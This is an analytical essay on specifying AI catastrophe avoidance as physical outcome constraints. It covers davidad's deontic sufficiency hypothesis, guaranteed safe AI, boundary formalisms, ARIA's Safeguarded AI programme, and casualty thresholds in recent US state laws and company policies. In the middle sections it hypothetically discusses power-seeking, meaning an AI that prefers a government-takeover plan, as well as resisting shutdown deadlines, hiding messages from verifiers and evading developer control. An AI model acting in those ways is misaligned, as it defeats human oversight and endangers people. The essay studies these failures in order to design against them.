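# Whether catastrophe avoidance can be specified as physical outcome constraints

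## What a physical outcome constraint is

A physical outcome constraint is a rule for an AI system that forbids certain outcomes, or caps their probability, and describes them in physical or resource terms such as deaths, damage, energy, matter or computing power. The rule does not refer to how good or bad the outcomes are. Some AI safety researchers hope that a modest set of such constraints could prevent the worst catastrophes, even though nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough for a machine to follow. One of them is David Dalrymple, also known as davidad, who launched the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 account by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, gives his example of a listener who has no deep understanding of music but can still protect their ears by keeping the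 sound below 80 decibels. The limit does not require the listener to judge the music or make the music better, and silence also satisfies it.

### The five parts of a constraint

A full constraint has five parts: a quantity, a threshold, a rule for attributing outcomes to the AI, a permitted probability of crossing the threshold, and a time horizon. "Below 80 decibels" gives only the first two, so it can't be enforced as it stands. Real hearing standards include details that it leaves out.

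The constrained quantity has to track the harm closely, and an obvious choice may not. Standards for portable music players used to limit maximum output to 100 dBA (decibels weighted towards the frequencies of human speech). Recordings then became increasingly compressed, which narrows the gap between loud and quiet passages. As Canadian Audiologist explains, a player could pass the output test while the listener's exposure easily exceeded 85 dBA. In 2018 the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union published a standard that instead limits the weekly dose of sound to the equivalent of 80 dBA for 40 hours.

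That standard specifies a time period, which Dalrymple's one-line version omits. A listener exposed to just under 80 decibels for all 168 hours of the week would comply with the one-line version but still receive about four times the recommended dose.

Noise limits also have a failure rate, which is usually unstated. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends a workplace limit of 85 dBA, and the Acoustical Society of America's *The safe noise level to prevent hearing loss is probably lower* points out that this does not protect every exposed worker. An AI's designers would have to write down the permitted probability of failure. They could hardly set it at zero, since almost any action carries some tiny chance of disaster.

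A constraint on a system that acts on a whole society has to specify which outcomes are attributable to the system. People die all the time for reasons unrelated to any AI, so a flat limit of 100 deaths worldwide would be exceeded within minutes. The usual way to decide which deaths count is to compare events with a baseline, often one in which the AI does nothing. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) gives as a sample specification a cap on the probability of some harm, relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 post by David "davidad" Dalrymple, proposed something similar. It would have scored only the effects of the AI's own actions for an initial period, while the AI built planetary-scale infrastructure.

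With all five parts in place, a constraint on deaths might read as follows (the numbers are only for illustration):

> In the year after its operators switch it on, the AI has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing more than 100 deaths that would not have happened had it done nothing.

As a formula:

$$P_{m,\pi}\left(\max_{0 \le t \le T} Q_t > c\right) \le p$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions given what it has observed so far, and $m$ is the world model, a mathematical description of how those actions affect the world. $Q_t$ is the number of deaths up to time $t$ that the attribution rule assigns to the AI. The threshold $c$ is 100, the horizon $T$ is one year, and $p$ is $10^{-6}$. Because of the maximum over $t$, the constraint covers the whole trajectory (the sequence of states and actions over the year), not just its end. This makes no difference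 for a running total of deaths, which can only grow, but it matters for a quantity like power consumption, which could pass the limit in March and be back under it by December.

For a system this large, a single probability distribution is more than anyone could honestly supply. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore let the world model return a whole set of distributions, without saying how likely each one is to be right. This is Knightian uncertainty, and a guarantee has to cover every member of the set:

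$$\sup_{P \in m(\pi)} P\left(\max_{0 \le t \le T} Q_t > c\right) \le p$$

The horizon also matters in practice because world models are always wrong somewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. One remedy is to deploy the system for a limited period and verify it again before each renewal. Kolly and Segerie mention a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents under it, though davidad had earlier suggested that the founders might choose a period of decades for the top level.

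An AI that works for only a week could still release something that kills people a year later, so $T$ has to cover the AI's effects as well as its activity.

### Goals, permitted acts and barriers

"Minimise deaths" and "cause at most 100 deaths" refer to the same quantity but would produce very different AI systems. There is always one more death to prevent, so an AI told to minimise deaths never finishes and could find a reason for almost any intervention. An AI that has met a limit gains nothing by reducing the number further. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore exclude unbounded scores from safety specifications, because an AI must be able to satisfy the specification completely and then have no reason to keep optimising. The limit can also be a minimum. For example, davidad wanted everyone to keep access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living, which a system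 can fully achieve. A separate task has to specify what the AI should work on.

Outcome constraints also differ from rules about permitted acts, which ban a kind of output regardless of its consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. To check this, an engineer needs the machine and a list of banned sequences. An outcome constraint aimed at the same danger would cap the number of people who fall ill. Checking it is harder because it requires a model of how molecules, laboratories and people behave. But the cap would still apply to a dangerous sequence that the rule about acts missed because nobody had listed it, provided the world model was good enough to foresee the illness.

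A physical barrier is a way to enforce a constraint. An amplifier that cannot play above 80 decibels is a barrier, and the 80-decibel limit is the constraint it enforces. AI chips that work only in one location or for a set time are also barriers, and so is "boxing", the practice of restricting the channels through which an AI can affect the outside world. A barrier can work as intended and still allow harm. For example, a boxed AI that can only send text can still send harmful text. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a different kind of barrier, which lets the AI's output through only if a formal check shows that it satisfies the specification.

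### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition is sufficient for safety if meeting it guarantees safety, and necessary if there is no safety without it. For someone who listens a few hours a day, staying below 80 decibels is sufficient but far from necessary. NIOSH, as the University of Illinois explains, recommends at most 8 hours at 85 dBA and halves the time for every additional 3 dBA. At a level of $L$ dBA the permitted time in hours is

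$$\frac{8}{2^{(L-85)/3}}$$

which gives 15 minutes at 100 dBA. Ten minutes at that volume breaks Dalrymple's limit and stays within the NIOSH recommendation.

The outcome to avoid with powerful AI is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. "The AI does not kill everyone" is a necessary condition for avoiding it but not a sufficient one, because people could survive and lose all say over their future. Dalrymple and colleagues call conditions "conservative" when they aim to be sufficient without being necessary. One of their examples, which is extremely strict, requires that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world.

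A conservative constraint rules out some actions that would have been safe, and people lose the good those actions would have done. It is much worse to rely on a condition that is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because some catastrophes can still happen when it is met. The case for physical constraints therefore depends on the whole set being sufficient, though no single constraint has to be. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is the conjecture that a limited, understandable and achievable set of constraints would make existential safety highly probable.

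### Guaranteed safe AI and its ladder of specifications

The formulas above fit into a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. It covers any approach that uses three components to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee.

The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI will observe. It need not predict everything. For instance, people are too complicated to model both accurately and readably, so the model can include a range of possible behaviour for each person, and the guarantee must hold across the whole range.

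The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Formally, it is a function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the constraint on deaths, that number would be the worst-case probability of more than 100 deaths within the year, and any value up to one in a million would be acceptable.

The verifier computes the number or bounds it, ideally with a proof that anyone can check by machine. The AI can stay completely opaque, since the proof concerns only the AI's behavior.

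All of this holds only relative to the world model, and a proof about a bad model gives little assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a model at least lets others inspect them. Operators can also watch for observations that contradict the model and switch to a backup system when they see one. That seems right, but building the model is a very large job. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction and says sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

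Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | Kind of specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
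| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks that link certain human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | A specification composed of parts that AI writes and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties, which take great effort to formalise |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

Physical constraints fall at different levels. A cap on sound pressure or computing power is at level 3, because an engineer can define the quantity in a few lines and measure it with an instrument. A cap on deaths is harder to specify, because the specification has to express, in the world model's variables, what counts as a person and when that person has died. Designers could train a neural network to recognise those things (level 4), have an AI draft definitions for humans to audit (level 5), or write the definitions by hand.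 A hand-written set meant to secure existential safety as a whole would be at level 6. The approach is attractive because it doesn't need level 7, which would require a full theory of human values.

Current work is much closer to level 3. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that the programme would stop funding its own specialised AI and put more into mathematical tools. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that international agreement on a verified gate for powerful AI has become less likely, and gives cybersecurity as the initial focus. A verified firewall would be useful, but it is far from a limit on deaths worldwide.

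### Why leave values out

Forbidding harm directly, the obvious alternative to a physical constraint, is difficult because "harm" is vague and reasonable people often disagree about whether someone has suffered any. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition that gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and every situation a default utility that represents what is normal there. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Somebody has to supply all those utilities and defaults, which they admit is, in a complex world model, "to put it mildly, a challenge". A physical constraint replaces the utilities with a count but still requires a comparison with an alternative course of events, so that part of the difficulty remains.

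Learning values from data is also difficult, because most sources of data about human preferences, even in unlimited amounts, are compatible with many different reward functions. People also contradict one another and themselves, and davidad calls the informal ways humans judge outcomes "buggy and inconsistent". His preferred model is law, which has reduced some very bad things over the centuries by defining them more and more formally, without any agreement on what a good life is.

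By contrast, engineers already know how to reason about physical quantities. They routinely specify controllers that keep a drone inside a safe region or bound the probability of a robot colliding with something. It is much less clear whether this experience carries over to a system that acts on the whole world.

Such a specification is "value-free" only in its content. Someone still has to choose whether to set the threshold at 10 deaths or 100, and the allowed probability at one in a million or one in a billion. These are choices about how much risk to impose on other people, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally settle them by collective deliberation. Setting these limits still requires agreement on far less than a complete account of what is good.

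The approach faces three main objections. Some catastrophes might not cross any physical limit, and a capable AI under pressure to satisfy a measurable proxy may well find them (a case of Goodhart's law). Limits strict enough to prevent catastrophe might also forbid most of the useful work that people want from a powerful AI. Finally, the attribution rule needs a baseline, so the same action could pass or fail depending on a disputed judgement about what would otherwise have happened.

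## The argument that limited constraints could be enough

The case for limited constraints rests on a conjecture that davidad stated in December 2022 and called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). Slightly reworded, it is:

> There is a set of human-understandable features that each give any finite trajectory in the world model a value from minus infinity up to 0. When every value is near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. Technologies within reach of known science could bring every value to 0 with high probability.

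A cap is easy to turn into such a feature. If $N(\tau)$ is the number of deaths that an AI causes on trajectory $\tau$, then a limit of 100 deaths becomes

$$f(\tau) = \min\big(0,\ 100 - N(\tau)\big)$$

which is 0 for any trajectory with 100 deaths or fewer and −50 for one with 150.

The conjecture has two halves. Write $f_1, \dots, f_k$ for the features and $\delta$ for a small tolerance. The sufficiency half is

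$$\text{if } f_i(\tau) \ge -\delta \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } P(\text{existential safety}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

and the feasibility half is that some policy $\pi$ achieves

$$P_\pi\big(f_i(\tau) \ge -\delta \text{ for every } i\big) \ge 1-\beta$$

Together, the feasibility and sufficiency claims make existential safety at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ probable, or about 98% if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1% each. A verifier can work on the feasibility claim because the world model defines both the features and the policy. Nobody can prove the sufficiency claim that way, because the features only stand in for the concept of "existential safety", and davidad claimed only reasonable confidence that they would do so well enough.

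The hypothesis does not mention physics. A feature could be anything that people understand and a world model can express, so the argument needs a separate premise to make the constraints physical. Pieced together from davidad's posts, the whole argument has five premises:

1. Avoiding existential catastrophe takes far less than a full specification of human values.
2. Some property Q of trajectories lies between everything people would endorse on reflection and "don't kill everyone". (This Q has nothing to do with the running total $Q_t$ used earlier.)
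3. Layered scientific models can ground Q in physics.
4. A powerful AI can achieve Q.
5. Q has to hold only for a limited period.

### Less than human values

In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (August 2023), davidad proposed specifying the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, without trying to specify "value". People would use the time gained to work on the harder problem of aligning AI with everything they care about.

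When asked about building trust in AI, davidad agreed that he would prefer systems people could trust as virtuous moral agents. But he feared that work on such systems would not succeed before somebody built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Premise 1 therefore depends partly on timing.

The premise seems right for extinction. People who disagree about taxes, religion and what makes a life go well can still agree that everyone dying would be a disaster, and they can recognise it without a theory of the good. The premise is less convincing for the other kind of existential catastrophe, the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because which prospects are worth keeping is a question about values. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, objected that people would have to settle such questions before they could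 specify a catastrophe in which AI-driven persuasion leaves everyone effectively insane. Davidad's own plan requires that most people remain "physically and mentally intact" so that they can change course later, and mental intactness is much harder to write as a feature than physical intactness.

### Boundaries as a candidate for Q

Davidad drew premise 2 as a chain of implications:

$$\text{all principles that human CEV would endorse} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \;\Rightarrow\; \text{don't kill everyone}$$

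CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Each arrow means that any trajectory satisfying the left side also satisfies the right. Davidad called the distance between the two ends a "vast moral gulf" and thought it plausible that something simple and natural lies inside it.

The hypothesis requires Q both to lie in the gulf and to imply existential safety, which is much stronger than the right-hand end of the chain. "Kill at most half of all people" presumably lies in the gulf too, but it would be a terrible safety specification. The argument therefore depends on which Q one picks.

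davidad was optimistic largely because two AI researchers, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, had made progress on formalising boundaries. Many obviously bad acts, such as stabbing someone, have in common that they break into something that is somebody's own. If mathematics can describe that breaking-in without reference to anyone's preferences, it might supply Q.

The mathematical tool is the Markov blanket. Take a person's inside $X$ (brain, organs), the outside world $E$, and a boundary $B$ between them. $B$ is a Markov blanket if, for anyone who knows the state of $B$, learning about the outside adds nothing to what they can infer about the inside:

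$$P(X, E \mid B) = P(X \mid B)\,P(E \mid B)$$

People change over time, so the useful version concerns one moment and the next. The inside's next state should depend on the present inside and the boundary, and on nothing else. One can measure departures from this with the conditional mutual information

$$I(X_{t+1};\, E_t \mid X_t,\, B_t)$$

which is how much better an observer could predict the inside's next state by also looking at the outside. If it is zero, every influence came through the boundary. If it is positive, something got in by another way, and that counts as a violation. Someone who reads a letter changes through their eyes, which are part of the boundary. A bullet changes the inside in a way that no record of sights, sounds, food and breath would predict, though a look at the gunman would.

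This works only if the boundary is described coarsely. Physical influences don't jump across space, so a bullet has to pass through the skin. In a model that followed the skin atom by atom, in tiny time steps, the bullet's whole influence would appear in $B$ and so wouldn't count as a violation. The modellers therefore have to decide which channels $B$ includes, which determines how the world may affect a person. They can't permit whatever a person eats and breathes, because poisoned food and infected air arrive the same way, and davidad expected boundaries to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics (though not from cancer, which develops inside the blanket).

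The mathematics is also unfinished. Mutual information is defined for a probability distribution, but the hypothesis requires features of single trajectories, and the world model supplies a set of distributions. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* could not find a full mathematical description of boundaries and doubted that one would be ready in time. Davidad replied that this was basically correct and that he had something closer to a research agenda than an engineering plan.

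He had sketched how boundaries might enter a score in August 2022, on Twitter. A "night-watchman" AI would provide a basic level of security for its citizens and do nothing else. One way to write its score is

$$U(\tau) = \min_i\ \min\big(b_i(\tau),\ r_i(\tau)\big)$$

where $b_i$ is 0 if nobody violated citizen $i$'s boundaries and negative otherwise, and $r_i$ is 0 if that citizen had baseline access to natural resources and negative if they fell short. Because of the minimum, the AI can't make up for one person's ruin with gains for billions of others. The drawback is that after one person has suffered a grave violation, slightly smaller violations of everybody else leave the score where it was.

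Only some of this is physical:

| Part of Q | What physics can describe | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A person's boundary | Skin, and the matter and energy that cross it | Which channels are permitted, and when consent makes a crossing acceptable |
| Baseline resources | Water, food and energy available to each person | How much is enough |
| The citizens | Where bodies are and what state they are in | Who counts (davidad allowed that some AIs might) |
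| Larger boundaries | Buildings, equipment, the movements of members | Whether organisations and communities have boundaries at all |

### Whether a finite list can be enough

One commenter in the online discussion *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* argued that no finitely specified set of duties would ensure existential safety, and that an AI that followed one could bring about a dystopia. The commenter reasoned that ethics is a style of behaviour, which people can describe in indefinitely many frameworks (neural, psychological, evolutionary and so on), each of which leaves something out. The commenter also gave three cases: a surgeon cuts into a patient; somebody kills Hitler in 1940; and an AI automates the entire economy, waits until people have lost the ability to run their civilisation, then stops maintaining the machines and lets everyone die.

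The surgeon and the assassin are counterexamples to the left arrow of davidad's chain, because they cross a boundary to do things that people would endorse on reflection. A Q that forbids these acts is conservative, and an AI's refusal to perform surgery would not cause human extinction. The automated economy is a much more serious counterexample to the right arrow, because everyone dies even though the AI crosses no boundary.

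Another participant replied that the patient has consented, and that an AI that breaks a promise to support people has stolen something from them. In the Hitler case, they suggested minimising net violations, but worried that this was nearly utilitarianism and left the question open. It is reasonable to appeal to consent and promises, but neither consent nor a promise is a physical quantity.

Davidad's resource floor handles the case of the automated economy better. When the farms stop, $r_i$ falls below 0 for everyone, so no theory of promising is needed. But the floor protects people only during the period that the features cover. If an AI with a fixed term shuts down on schedule and people have forgotten how to farm by then, the shutdown will kill them just after that period ends. Q therefore needs another feature for whether people can carry on without the system at the end of its term.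 Davidad hoped that the AI would care about "gracefully shutting itself down on time", but a designer would have to specify what "gracefully" covers.

The general argument about frameworks is weaker than the cases. A list of constraints can guarantee one outcome while leaving out most of ethics. Building codes, for example, are finite and incomplete, yet buildings that comply with them rarely fall down. The comparison is limited, however, because builders don't search through millions of designs for the one that scores best under the code. An AI that searches this way could easily find a plan that complies with the constraints and is still a disaster.

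davidad planned for this. Some of his AI tools would generate trajectories that satisfy every current requirement and that people would nonetheless strongly disapprove of, so that the designers could add what they had forgotten. Such a search can find omissions, but it can't show that none remain. He also wrote that if any of his hypotheses failed, the failure would be detectable before deployment and the project would be a flop, as opposed to a catastrophe. That is true of the feasibility half, since if no policy passes the check, nobody deploys one. It is doubtful for the sufficiency half. With a feature missing, a policy can pass every check and go into use.

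The list also depends on who has to agree to it. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* imagined two people who are each committed to punishing heretics, with definitions so different that everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Both regard any improvement in a heretic's life as a change for the worse, so no change that helps anybody is acceptable to both. Two such people are enough to cause this problem in a population of billions. This is a problem for a plan like davidad's, which looked for changes that everyone would consider improvements. Two people couldn't block a majority vote, and his 2022 design did end with something like a weighted majority vote on whether to deploy. The content of Q then depends partly on a political procedure.

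### Grounding Q in physics

Davidad supports premise 3 by arguing that physical phenomena are likely to stay the same even if AI transforms the world, and that scientific explanations of them are compact enough for people to understand. He wanted AI systems of roughly human ability to help formalise each layer of science, from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics, and the relations between layers. People could then write a specification in high-level terms and trace every term down to physics.

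A commenter on the 2022 post illustrated the idea with an old puzzle in AI safety. The bottom layer of the model is quantum chemistry and the top layer has strawberries and plates. The AI must come with a proof that it will put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level, and have no other high-level effect. The proof has to hold with fairly high probability in every model in a large set. If a plan conceals something dangerous, the hope is that the danger shows up at the top level of at least one of those models and makes the proof fail.

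In a July 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple stressed that such a model is not a simulator. It would not forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but it might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He thinks science already has the right theories at the scale of human infrastructure, and that many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI assistance, could audit a formal version of them. The best engineering designs and the proofs about them would be incomprehensibly complex, he said, but the proofs' assumptions would be just about comprehensible.

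Computation is a serious obstacle. A commenter on the 2023 list argued that the space of possible states is far too large for existing model checkers, so the modellers would have to merge states and lose precision. Davidad pointed to interval abstraction, which divides a continuous space into finitely many cells and records, for each pair of cells, a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving from one to the other. The worst case over those ranges gives a bound that is valid for the original model but may be too loose to use. For example, suppose a policy is harmless, but the coarse model can only guarantee a risk below one in a million per step. Over 1,000 steps the provable bound is about one in a thousand, so the policy would fail a check that requires a total risk below one in a million.

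Davidad accepted that outcome because the AI would stay in its box. He also agreed that current methods would not scale well, and said building world models out of composable parts might be "the hard part" of AI safety.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to write the bridging relations. Premise 3 is plausible for limits on heat, flow and chemical reactions, because the physical sciences have good formal models of them. But "person", "consent" and "mentally intact" don't appear in any physical theory. Davidad himself attributed most of the difficulty of specifying "no catastrophe" to the step from high-level human concepts to the mechanisms by which an AI acts on the world.

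### Achieving Q without seizing power

An AI can avoid violating anyone's boundaries by doing nothing. Davidad's night watchman has the much harder job of stopping citizens and other AIs from violating each other's boundaries. He acknowledged that this takes dangerous capabilities, and that a single robustness failure in the watchman could be catastrophic. He put the chance of his plan working in time at about 30%.

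An AI with that job also has a reason to gather power, since controlling more of the world makes it more likely to achieve almost any goal. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes several restrictions on the score that the AI maximises, each of which removes a particular incentive.

The score is bounded. An upper limit lets the AI finish, as with the caps described earlier. In 2022 the features had no lower limit, but by 2023 davidad wanted bounds at both ends, or a yes or no to whether a catastrophe occurred. He gave no separate reason for the lower bound, but without one, remote disasters can dominate the expected score. A one-in-a-billion chance of a score of $-10^{12}$ contributes −1,000, which outweighs a certain loss of 100. An AI that maximises such a score could take drastic measures against far-fetched disasters and neglect likely ones. With a floor at −1,000, the same remote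 chance contributes only −0.000001.

The score applies to whole trajectories, including the AI's own actions. Otherwise, davidad wrote, the ends may always justify the means. For example, an AI could confine everyone to their homes for a year and release them on the last evening. A score based only on the final state might be the same as if everyone had been free all year, but a score based on the whole trajectory can reflect the confinement.

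Finally, the score has a cap on probability, for which davidad suggested 98%. Even a yes-or-no goal gives an AI a reason to seek power if it maximises the probability of "yes", because in an uncertain world more power always buys a little more certainty. Suppose a modest plan avoids catastrophe with probability 98.5%, and a plan that involves taking over the world's governments does so with probability 99.9%. An AI that maximises the probability chooses the takeover. If the score is instead

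$$\min\big(P(\text{no catastrophe}),\ 0.98\big)$$

both plans score 0.98, and the takeover gains the AI nothing.

The cap makes the AI indifferent between the two plans, and davidad noted that the easiest plan to find might still involve unacceptable power-seeking. He therefore added a penalty for diverging from the status quo and a shutdown timer, so that acquiring power would help the AI only if it produced results within a short time.

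Taken literally, a 98% cap also leaves the AI with no reason to reduce a 2% chance of catastrophe, which is 20,000 times the one-in-a-million limit in the earlier example. The 98% figure was only an illustration, but whether it can safely be raised depends on which catastrophes count. If the AI must prevent catastrophes from every source, it can get from 98% to 99.9999% only by controlling more of what other people do. If only catastrophes that the AI itself causes count, it can reach 99.9999% by doing less, so the cap can be set very close to 1. Premise 4 is fairly safe on that narrow reading. On the wide reading, which davidad needed to protect people from other AIs, designers must choose between tolerating substantial risk and rewarding the AI for controlling people.

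By 2026 Dalrymple's technical claim had become narrower. He told The Cognitive Revolution that safety cases are possible for applications in which people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard. One of his examples is a factory with a proof that its robots make protective masks and nothing else. Another is a boxed superintelligence that receives only problems with a single correct answer. Perhaps 50 ranked tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature, would ensure that each problem has only one answer, so that the system can't hide a message in a design. He guessed that tasks that can be specified this way generate 5% to 12% of GDP.

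### A limited period

Under premise 5, the designers can postpone the hardest questions. In 2022 davidad said he was fairly confident that people could train high-performing AI systems with time limits so that the systems avoid lock-in (an arrangement nobody can later undo). With a shutdown timer as he defines it, nothing that happens after the deadline affects the AI's reward. The AI then has no reason to talk people out of the deadline unless training has given it some other goal, and formal verification is supposed to rule out such a goal.

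A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* posed a dilemma about how long protection against catastrophe should last. If it lasts forever, the AI may one day have to judge a future in which nanobots have taken the world apart, recorded how it was, and built computers that run complicated calculations on the records. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the moral worth of those calculations. Banning such futures would give up a great deal of possible value, and permitting them would allow all sorts of disasters. If the protection is temporary, an unfriendly AI can wait for it to end.

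The commenter suggested that the protective system could stop any other powerful AI that human experts had not approved with a cryptographic key, and davidad confirmed that this was his plan. This answers the dilemma, but it adds a worldwide ban on unapproved AI to the limits on harm already in Q, and people have to decide who holds the keys and what "powerful" means. The period also has to end with humanity able to choose again. A society that has lost that ability has already suffered an existential catastrophe, even if every physical feature stayed at 0.

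### What became of the programme

The plan became ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which had £59 million in funding. Dalrymple's original thesis, published in February 2024, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check whether an autonomous agent stays within agreed limits, both before and during the agent's use. The programme aimed to challenge three claims: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that training AI to meet such a specification would be uncompetitive, and that no one would use the result.

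It also had a political aim. Dalrymple argued that rival powers would have reason to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if the route to safety took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He thought people at the time expected it to take 30 years and deliver 3%.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its selection of a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had come to think it more likely than not that ARIA would find no team worth funding. The cancellation freed £18 million for the mathematical tools. ARIA then dropped a planned round of applications in physical systems such as power grids, saying that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that companies might keep high-risk AI from open release.

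ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years. ARIA's directors typically serve three-year terms, so the handover alone is weak evidence of lost confidence in the approach. He stayed on as a technical adviser.

Ammann's May 2026 thesis changes the goal from a gatekeeper for powerful AI to verifying software and other artefacts as fast as AI agents can produce them. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. An engineer can prove a great deal about such code without modelling how societies or human bodies behave, so these projects do little to test whether a list of outcome constraints could prevent an existential catastrophe.

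Ammann's two reasons for the change, fast AI progress and fading prospects for international agreement, are practical and political. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he still considers the approach technically feasible, but he no longer assumes that every actor with enough computing power would adopt it. He blamed in particular a Chinese effort, reported by Reuters, to end dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. These reasons weaken premises 4 and 5 in practice, because a temporary ban on unapproved AI can't work if major powers refuse to take part, but they don't bear on the sufficiency half of the hypothesis.

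According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 Dalrymple also cut his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If he is right, there is less need for value-free constraints than he once thought, but they are no more or less likely to be sufficient. The original programme would not have settled whether they are sufficient, because it planned to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where operators already know which failures they want to avoid.

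## Counting deaths and damage

For society as a whole, the most obvious failure to avoid is mass death, followed by large-scale destruction of property. Lawmakers and AI companies have already put numbers on both, and their texts show how much of a casualty constraint people have written down so far.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

California, New York and Illinois use practically the same definition of catastrophic risk. It comes from California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.) The harm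 must arise from a single incident of one of these kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, but it does not cap the number of people a model may kill. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". The threshold for these is much lower than 50 casualties, since one injury from loss of control of a model is enough.

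New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). The amended text adopts California's definition and adds that a developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm (New York State Senate, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds yearly outside audits of whether a developer has followed the rules on plans and disclosure. Nobody has to certify that the probability of a catastrophe is below a particular number. Illinois's governor signed the act in July 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

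The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, sets no casualty threshold for catastrophe. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide from the AI evaluation group METR, point out that the code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. A casualty count would be a poor measure of manipulation, which can do harm without killing anyone.

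Two AI companies have used much higher numbers than the states. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The policy has since been revised many times, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and external review. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm with almost the same figures. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to severe harm without giving a number.

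| Rule | Deaths or damage | Causal link | Single incident? | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Model "materially" contributes | Yes | Published plan and risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days; fines up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Yes | Similar duties; reports within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
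| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Yes | As in New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | No figure for catastrophe; one death is reportable | Model "directly or indirectly" led to the death | No | Report within 10 days; separate capability tiers decide whether a model may go ahead |
| Anthropic (2023) | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Model directly causes the harm, which would not otherwise have occurred | No | Stronger safeguards at each capability level |
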